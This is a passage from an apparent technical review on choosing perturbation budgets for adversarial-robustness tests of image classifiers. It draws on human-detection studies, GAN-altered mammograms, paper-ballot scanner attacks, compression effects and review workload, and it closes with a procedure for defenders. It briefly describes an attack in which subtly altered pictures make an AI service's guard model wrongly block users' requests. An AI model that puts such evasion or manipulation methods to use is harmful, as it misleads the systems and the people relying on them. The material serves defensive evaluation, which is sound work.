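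A curve also lets us estimate how well an attacker could do by using the smallest perturbation that works on each photograph, rather than one budget for all of them as in the earlier calculation. The table gives this estimate for ResNet50 with standard adversarial training. It again uses the assumed detection rates, and it treats each photograph as if it needed the largest budget in its range.

| Smallest budget that works | Errors | Assumed share missed | Unnoticed errors |
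|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/255 | 6.8 points | 80% | 5.5 points |
| Above 1/255, up to 2/255 | 5.6 points | 70% | 3.9 points |
| Above 2/255, up to 4/255 | 8.8 points | 40% | 3.5 points |
| Above 4/255, up to 8/255 | 8.8 points | 20% | 1.8 points |
| Total | 30.0 points | | 14.7 points |

The careful attacker gets 14.7 points of unnoticed errors, compared with 8.7 for the best single budget. Almost two-thirds of those errors come from photographs that need no more than 2/255. The peak at mid-sized budgets disappears because the attacker no longer adds visible noise to photographs where a fainter perturbation would have worked. This result supports testing small budgets more strongly than the fixed-budget calculation does, although it still depends on the assumed detection rates.

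### The case for larger budgets

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, argue that models should also resist perturbations that people can see. At 16/255, many CIFAR-10 thumbnails look altered but still plainly show the same object, so a model that misclassifies them makes a mistake a person wouldn't. In this view, the perturbation limit should depend on whether people can still recognize the object, even if they notice the change.

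However, some pictures start to look like a different class at a budget of 16/255. In one example, a frog starts to look like a deer, but standard adversarial training still labels it "frog". Such changes in appearance occur mostly in attacks on adversarially trained models, where the perturbations tend to resemble the wrong class. At 32/255, so many pictures change their apparent class that Addepalli and colleagues consider robustness at that budget irrelevant in practice.

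Simply raising the training budget also works badly. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for two methods, tested with AutoAttack at 8/255 and with GAMA, another gradient-based attack, at 16/255.

| Method | Training budget | Clean | At 8/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| Standard adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
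| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |

Standard adversarial training at 16/255 gains 11 points of robustness at that budget but loses 16 points of clean accuracy. TRADES gets worse on all three measures, including robustness at the budget it was trained for.

Addepalli and colleagues' method uses ordinary adversarial training for perturbations up to 12/255. Above that, it alternates between two kinds of perturbation. The first is made with a penalty based on LPIPS that keeps the perturbed picture looking similar to the original, and the model learns to give the same answer as for the clean picture. The second kind may change what the picture shows, so the model learns a mixture of its answers to the clean picture and to a more strongly perturbed one. They report better robustness than earlier methods at both 8/255 and 16/255.

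They assume, based on examples rather than a detection study, that perturbations of 8/255 are imperceptible in CIFAR-10 thumbnails and never change the label. But in a small human study of thumbnails attacked at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that the original label no longer fitted about 10% of the pictures, which contradicts the assumption about labels. If so, more than a third of their best model's errors at that budget could be on pictures that people would also label differently. The attack-caused errors in the unnoticed-error formula may also include some pictures whose original label is no longer correct.

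Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, goes further and rejects the requirement that a perturbation be imperceptible. He proposes plotting how accuracy falls for people and for models over the whole range of perturbation sizes. A model would count as robust enough if it keeps working for as long as people do. His main reason is that many systems process images that nobody checks. In those systems the detection rate is zero at every budget, and the adversarially trained ResNet50 has 6.8, 12.4, 21.3 and 30.0 points of unnoticed errors at the four budgets, so the largest perturbation does the most damage.

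## Deciding which budgets a deployed vision system must withstand

The argument for putting small perturbations first assumes that a person looks at the image. Redgrave and Czajka make it in a few sentences after their survey results. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. People usually miss perturbations of 1/255 or 2/255.
2. People usually notice perturbations of 4/255 or more.
3. Someone who notices a perturbation can explain the model's mistake, and so correct it and learn from it.
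4. Mistakes caused by perturbations that nobody notices are therefore the greater risk, and low-budget robustness matters most.

### Noticing the perturbation and noticing the mistake

The first step has the best support. Participants in the bird survey almost always missed perturbations of 1/255, and other studies of photographs on screens also found low detection rates at 1/255 and 2/255.

The second step depends on the attack. At 8/255, people noticed over 80% of the perturbed bird photographs but only 27.4% of the images in a 2026 test of an attack on vision-language models. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) found an even wider spread at about 13/255. In its survey, 127 people rated how altered each picture looked, from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very much visible). Ratings of 0 or 1 made up 82% of the total for one attack and 9% for another. An attacker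 who chooses the method carefully can therefore hide a large perturbation from many viewers.

Nobody seems to have tested the third step. Participants in the bird survey never saw a model's wrong answer, so we don't know whether they could have explained one. An operator who notices grain also can't tell from it what the unaltered picture showed. A hospital can fetch the original scan from its archive and run the model again, but a content moderator may have no other copy.

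The fourth step is to assume that a viewer who doesn't notice the perturbation won't notice the model's mistake either. Zhou and colleagues point out that a domain expert may easily catch an attack with invisible noise, because the model's answer no longer fits the picture. For example, a radiologist who sees healthy tissue labelled as cancer has reason to distrust the model. This protection fails if the viewer can't judge the picture unaided, as most people couldn't if they had to tell apart 200 species of bird. It is also weaker if the perturbation nudges the viewer towards the model's wrong answer.

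The argument therefore works best for systems in which a person can look for tampering but can't easily check the answer.

### Breast images that match the wrong answer

An attacker can also defeat an expert's check by changing what the picture shows, as in the fake mammograms that Zhou and colleagues gave to radiologists. A generative network inserted or removed signs of cancer in 363 images that a diagnosis model had classified correctly, and the model misclassified 251 of the resulting fakes. It called 42 of the 44 cancer images negative after the network removed the signs of cancer, and 209 of the 319 healthy images positive after the network inserted them.

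Before training, the five radiologists caught 29% to 71% of the fakes overall, but their results differed by type of alteration, as did the effect of training:

| Radiologist's experience | Inserted cancers recognised as fake, before training | After | Removed cancers recognised as fake, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 30% | 32% | 24% | 22% |
| 13 years | 53% | 72% | 39% | 32% |
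| 12 years | 35% | 49% | 34% | 59% |
| 7 years | 71% | 67% | 68% | 84% |
| Under 1 year | 43% | 28% | 50% | 22% |

Images with a cancer removed are arguably the more dangerous kind, because a patient could go untreated. After training, two radiologists got better at recognising them and three got worse. Each saw fewer than 40 such images per session, so a single image changes a radiologist's detection rate by almost 3 percentage points. Taking more time didn't help much either. In the session before training, the most accurate radiologist judged the 436 images in 51 minutes, about seven seconds each, while the least experienced took 136 minutes.

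These attacks altered the anatomy with generated content and had no perturbation budget, so we can't infer from the rates whether radiologists would notice noise of 1/255 or 8/255. The rates do show that expert review is an unreliable safeguard when the altered image supports the wrong diagnosis. A hospital that tests its model only against small-budget noise has not tested it against this kind of attack.

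A hospital could use a program to detect noise that people can't see. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained detectors to tell clean cancer images from perturbed ones. At a budget of 0.004, about 1/255, the best detector correctly classified 100% of the test CT scans and mammograms and 90% of the brain MRIs. The detectors did worse on smaller perturbations, and the test attacks were similar to the one used in training. An attacker who knows about a detector can also try to fool it, and Gilmer and colleagues note that researchers had already broken many earlier detectors by 2018. Still, a detector may catch a perturbation that every person misses.

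### Ballots on screen and on paper

Most voters in the United States mark paper ballots, which a scanner then reads. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six machine-learning models could tell an empty bubble from a filled one if someone had tampered with the printing of blank ballots. None of the six is used in real voting machines. The attack fails if a voter notices that a bubble looks wrong.

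Mahmood and colleagues set the limit for unnoticeable perturbations at 8/255 on a screen and 16/255 on paper. They based both limits on their own inspection of example images and report no test with voters. They don't explain why the limit is higher on paper, but printing probably hides much of the pattern. A laser printer imitates grey with tiny black dots, and the printed bubbles came out darker and noisier than the digital originals. The experts who voted on a limit for the 2026 follow-up, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, also chose 16/255.

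On a screen, 16/255 is a high budget. In one of the studies described earlier, people picked out the perturbed image 88% of the time at that size. If the researchers and the experts are right about paper, a defender can't use the same division between low and high budgets for printed bubbles as for photographs on a screen. A test with voters would need to show whole ballots, because voters can compare an altered bubble with the unaltered ones printed next to it.

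Paper ballots also make it possible to correct a mistake even when nobody notices the perturbation that caused it. Officials can audit an election by having people read a sample of the ballots, and a person would see an empty bubble as empty. Such an audit can reveal that the reported winner is wrong even if nobody finds out why. But the ballots protect the result only if someone checks them, and small error rates can matter. Mahmood and colleagues describe a race with a 2-point margin in which 12% of voters leave the choice blank. If the model misreads one in ten of the altered bubbles, the losing candidate can come out ahead, so a robust accuracy of 90%, which would be a record on most image benchmarks, isn't enough here.

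### What printing, cameras and compression remove

A perturbation of one or two levels works only if the model receives almost exactly the pixel values the attacker computed. Many systems change those values first. A printer can't reproduce every shade of grey. A camera blends neighbouring pixels, adds noise and records different colours as the light changes. Resizing an image averages away fine detail. Mahmood and colleagues found that shrinking perturbed images from 224 × 224 to 40 × 50 pixels and enlarging them again removed most of the perturbation.

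In the first study, an attack at 16/255 made all six models misread every blank bubble on screen. After printing and scanning, two models made no mistakes, two misread 4% and 16% of the bubbles, and two misread 86% and 100%. Results also varied by model in the follow-up study, where two of the four models got every image wrong on screen at 16/255 and every image right after printing, while the other two hardly improved. The attacks in the first study did not account for printing or scanning, and an attack that did might survive better. A defender therefore can't assume that printing will protect a particular model without testing it.

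JPEG compression describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a mixture of patterns, from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most heavily for the finest ones. If it rounds a strength to the nearest multiple of 10, a perturbation that changes that strength by 3 will usually vanish, but it will sometimes push the rounded value to the next multiple and become a change of 10.

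Panebianco and colleagues compressed images from four attacks that use only a model's outputs. They counted an image as surviving if the model's confidence in the wrong answer fell by less than 0.05. The compression test used a budget of 0.1 (about 26/255), twice the budget in their survey of viewers.

| Attack | Survived compression | Rated 0 or 1 by viewers, at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 82.3% |
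| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 62.6% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 27.2% |
| Square | 15.3% | 8.9% |

The attack that was hardest to notice was also the one that compression damaged most often, perhaps because compression removes the same faint detail that people overlook. But ECLIPSE, the researchers' own attack, survived compression most often and was the second hardest to notice, so a perturbation doesn't have to be obvious to survive compression. Some images that failed the strict survival test may still have fooled the model.

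Even perturbations with a budget of 26/255 rarely survived intact, which suggests that many attacks at 1/255 would fail against a system that recompresses everything it receives. These attacks are still a threat where an attacker can send a file directly to the model. Robust accuracy is therefore most informative when the tester resizes and compresses the perturbed images in the same way as real inputs.

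### Attackers who don't need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone would attack only with changes indistinguishable from the original. In 2018 they couldn't find a compelling one. They sorted attackers by what they have to preserve:

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| An exact likeness to a given original | No compelling example found |
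| The content of a given picture | A pirated broadcast that viewers can still follow |
| An unsuspicious appearance | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| A message or function | An advertisement in a spam image |
| Nothing | Any input that unlocks a stolen phone |

A small perturbation budget describes only the first row. For the other rows, it excludes most of what the attacker could do. Researchers often use the example of someone who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues argue that knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and always works. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

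An attacker can also submit ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this easier, because it lowers accuracy on unmodified images. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagrees with the others about how much such errors matter. He argues that security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models, as those caused by adversarial perturbations often are.

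There is little evidence that real attackers use perturbations like those in the benchmarks. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the security researcher Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify an attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites them on the lack of concrete evidence of such attacks on network security systems. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews publicly documented attacks and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice. But a perturbation that nobody notices is unlikely to appear in incident records, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence that attackers don't use small perturbations than that they don't use obvious ones.

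Concealment can still help an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone stops it. More recent research also describes attacks that depend on concealment, including the ballot example and one in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026). In the latter, an attacker posts subtly altered harmless pictures online. When people include these pictures in requests to an AI service, a guard model that screens for unsafe content wrongly blocks the requests. The attack relies on people not noticing the changes and continuing to share the pictures.

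The people who share these pictures never see the originals, so the pictures only have to look ordinary. They might still look ordinary at a budget that people would notice if they saw the original alongside. The scenario also supports Redgrave and Czajka's point about mistakes that people can't explain, because users would see that the service had refused their request but have no reason to suspect the picture.

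In systems where nobody looks at the images, which are Borji's main concern, the case for low-budget priority disappears.

### When attacks are rare

Operators who are busy and have not been warned about perturbations probably miss more of them at every budget than study participants do, so larger budgets are more dangerous than one would conclude from the studies' detection rates.

Even operators who do as well as study participants would struggle to pick out attacks when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million images are perturbed and that reviewers detect 80% of the perturbations, with a false-alarm rate of 20%. They would flag 80 attacks and 199,980 clean images, so only about one flagged image in 2,500 would be an attack. Rechecking the flagged images at ten seconds each would take about 556 hours.

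Reviewers could demand more evidence before they flag an image, but then they would miss more attacks. The table assumes that their sensitivity (d′) stays the same:

| False-alarm rate | Clean images flagged | Attacks flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 199,980 | 80 |
| 5% | 49,995 | 52 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8 |

A detection rate of 80% at 8/255 is therefore a poor reason to ignore that budget in a system with a million images and few attacks. Human review works better when it covers fewer images. Suppose the model's answer leads to action for only 10,000 of the images, including all 100 attacks. If reviewers check only those, they will flag 80 attacks and 1,980 clean images, so about one in 26 flagged images will be an attack.

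A defence that lowers clean accuracy is also harder to justify when attacks are rare. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended model makes fewer errors overall than an undefended model only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. That test used a ten-step attack, and a stronger one might have raised the threshold. Goodfellow advises estimating how often attackers will be present, since "never" is usually too optimistic and "always" too pessimistic.

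An error caused by an attack may also cost more than an ordinary one. If attackers perturb a share q of the images, a defence is worthwhile when the cost of an attack-caused error, as a multiple of the cost of an ordinary one, is greater than:

[(1 − q) / q] × [clean accuracy lost / attack-caused errors prevented]

Both quantities in the second bracket are shares of images. With one attack per 10,000 images, the model in that comparison is worth using only if an attack-caused error does about 760 times as much harm as an ordinary one. For the bird classifier with friendly adversarial training, at 1/255 and with the 20% detection rate assumed earlier, the ratio is about 5,900. A defender might accept such a ratio for a security checkpoint but probably not for a birdwatching app.

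### Training at 8/255 to cover everything smaller

It may seem safest to choose the model with the best score at 8/255, since resisting that budget includes resisting every smaller one. But the ranking can change at lower budgets, as it did for the bird classifiers. Redgrave and Czajka's results for WideResNet on CIFAR-100 show what this means for a defender's choice:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
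|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 57.4% | 50.7% | 44.2% | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| TRADES | 58.1% | 50.8% | 44.7% | 33.8% | 18.0% |
| FAT | 63.0% | 55.1% | 47.5% | 34.1% | 15.5% |
| SIP-AT, synthetic maps | 63.9% | 55.0% | 46.7% | 32.1% | 13.0% |

TRADES beats friendly adversarial training (FAT) by 2.5 points at 8/255 but trails it by 4.3 points at 1/255 and 4.9 points on clean images. A defender who compares only the last column, 8/255, would choose TRADES even though it makes more mistakes in every other column. FAT is the better choice if people reliably catch 8/255 perturbations in the defender's system, but TRADES might be better if nobody looks at the images and attackers are common.

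### Budgets in tests of multimodal models

Recent tests of models that take both pictures and text use high budgets. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses 8/255, and *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares attacks at 16/255. One possible reason is that these attacks are often harder than attacks on a classifier with fixed labels. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, for example, the attacker has to fool the guard model whatever text a user sends with the picture.

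The human data don't justify assuming that perturbations at 8/255 or 16/255 are either invisible or obvious. Participants in the second study missed most perturbations even at 16/255, so an attack with a high budget can still be hard to notice. Testing only at 8/255 or 16/255 also doesn't show whether the model fails at 1/255 or 2/255, where people would notice even less.

### A procedure for choosing budgets

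*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) recommends adjusting perturbation limits to suit the image's content, the viewing conditions and the application. A defender can do this by answering five questions in order.

1. Who sees the image before the model's answer takes effect? If nobody does, choose budgets by whether the content stays clear and ignore detection rates. Include attacks with no pixel budget, such as patches, crops and replaced images. If someone does look, find out whether they can also judge the answer, because an expert may catch a mistake without noticing any noise.

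2. What can that person compare the image with? Measure detection and false alarms with the comparison, screen or paper that people use at work, and test smooth and textured images separately.

3. How often do attacks happen, and how many images can people review? Multiply the false-alarm rate by the number of clean images before counting on human review. If the result is more than the staff can handle, treat perturbations as unnoticed at every budget, or send people only the images on which the model's answer has serious consequences.

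4. What does a mistake cost, and can anyone undo it later? An archive of original scans or a stack of paper ballots makes correction possible even when nobody saw the perturbation. Compare the cost of an attack-caused error with that of the ordinary errors that a defence adds. Set the robust accuracy the system needs from the harm that the remaining errors could do, as in the ballot example, where 90% was too low.

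5. Which budgets should the test report include? For photographs on a screen, report clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with the measured detection and false-alarm rates beside them. Add 16/255 for print, for multimodal models and for systems that nobody watches. Run each test twice, once on the exact perturbed files and once after the printing, photographing or compression that real inputs go through. Give the most weight to the budgets that cause the most costly uncorrected errors in the second test, or in the first if an attacker can send files directly to the model.
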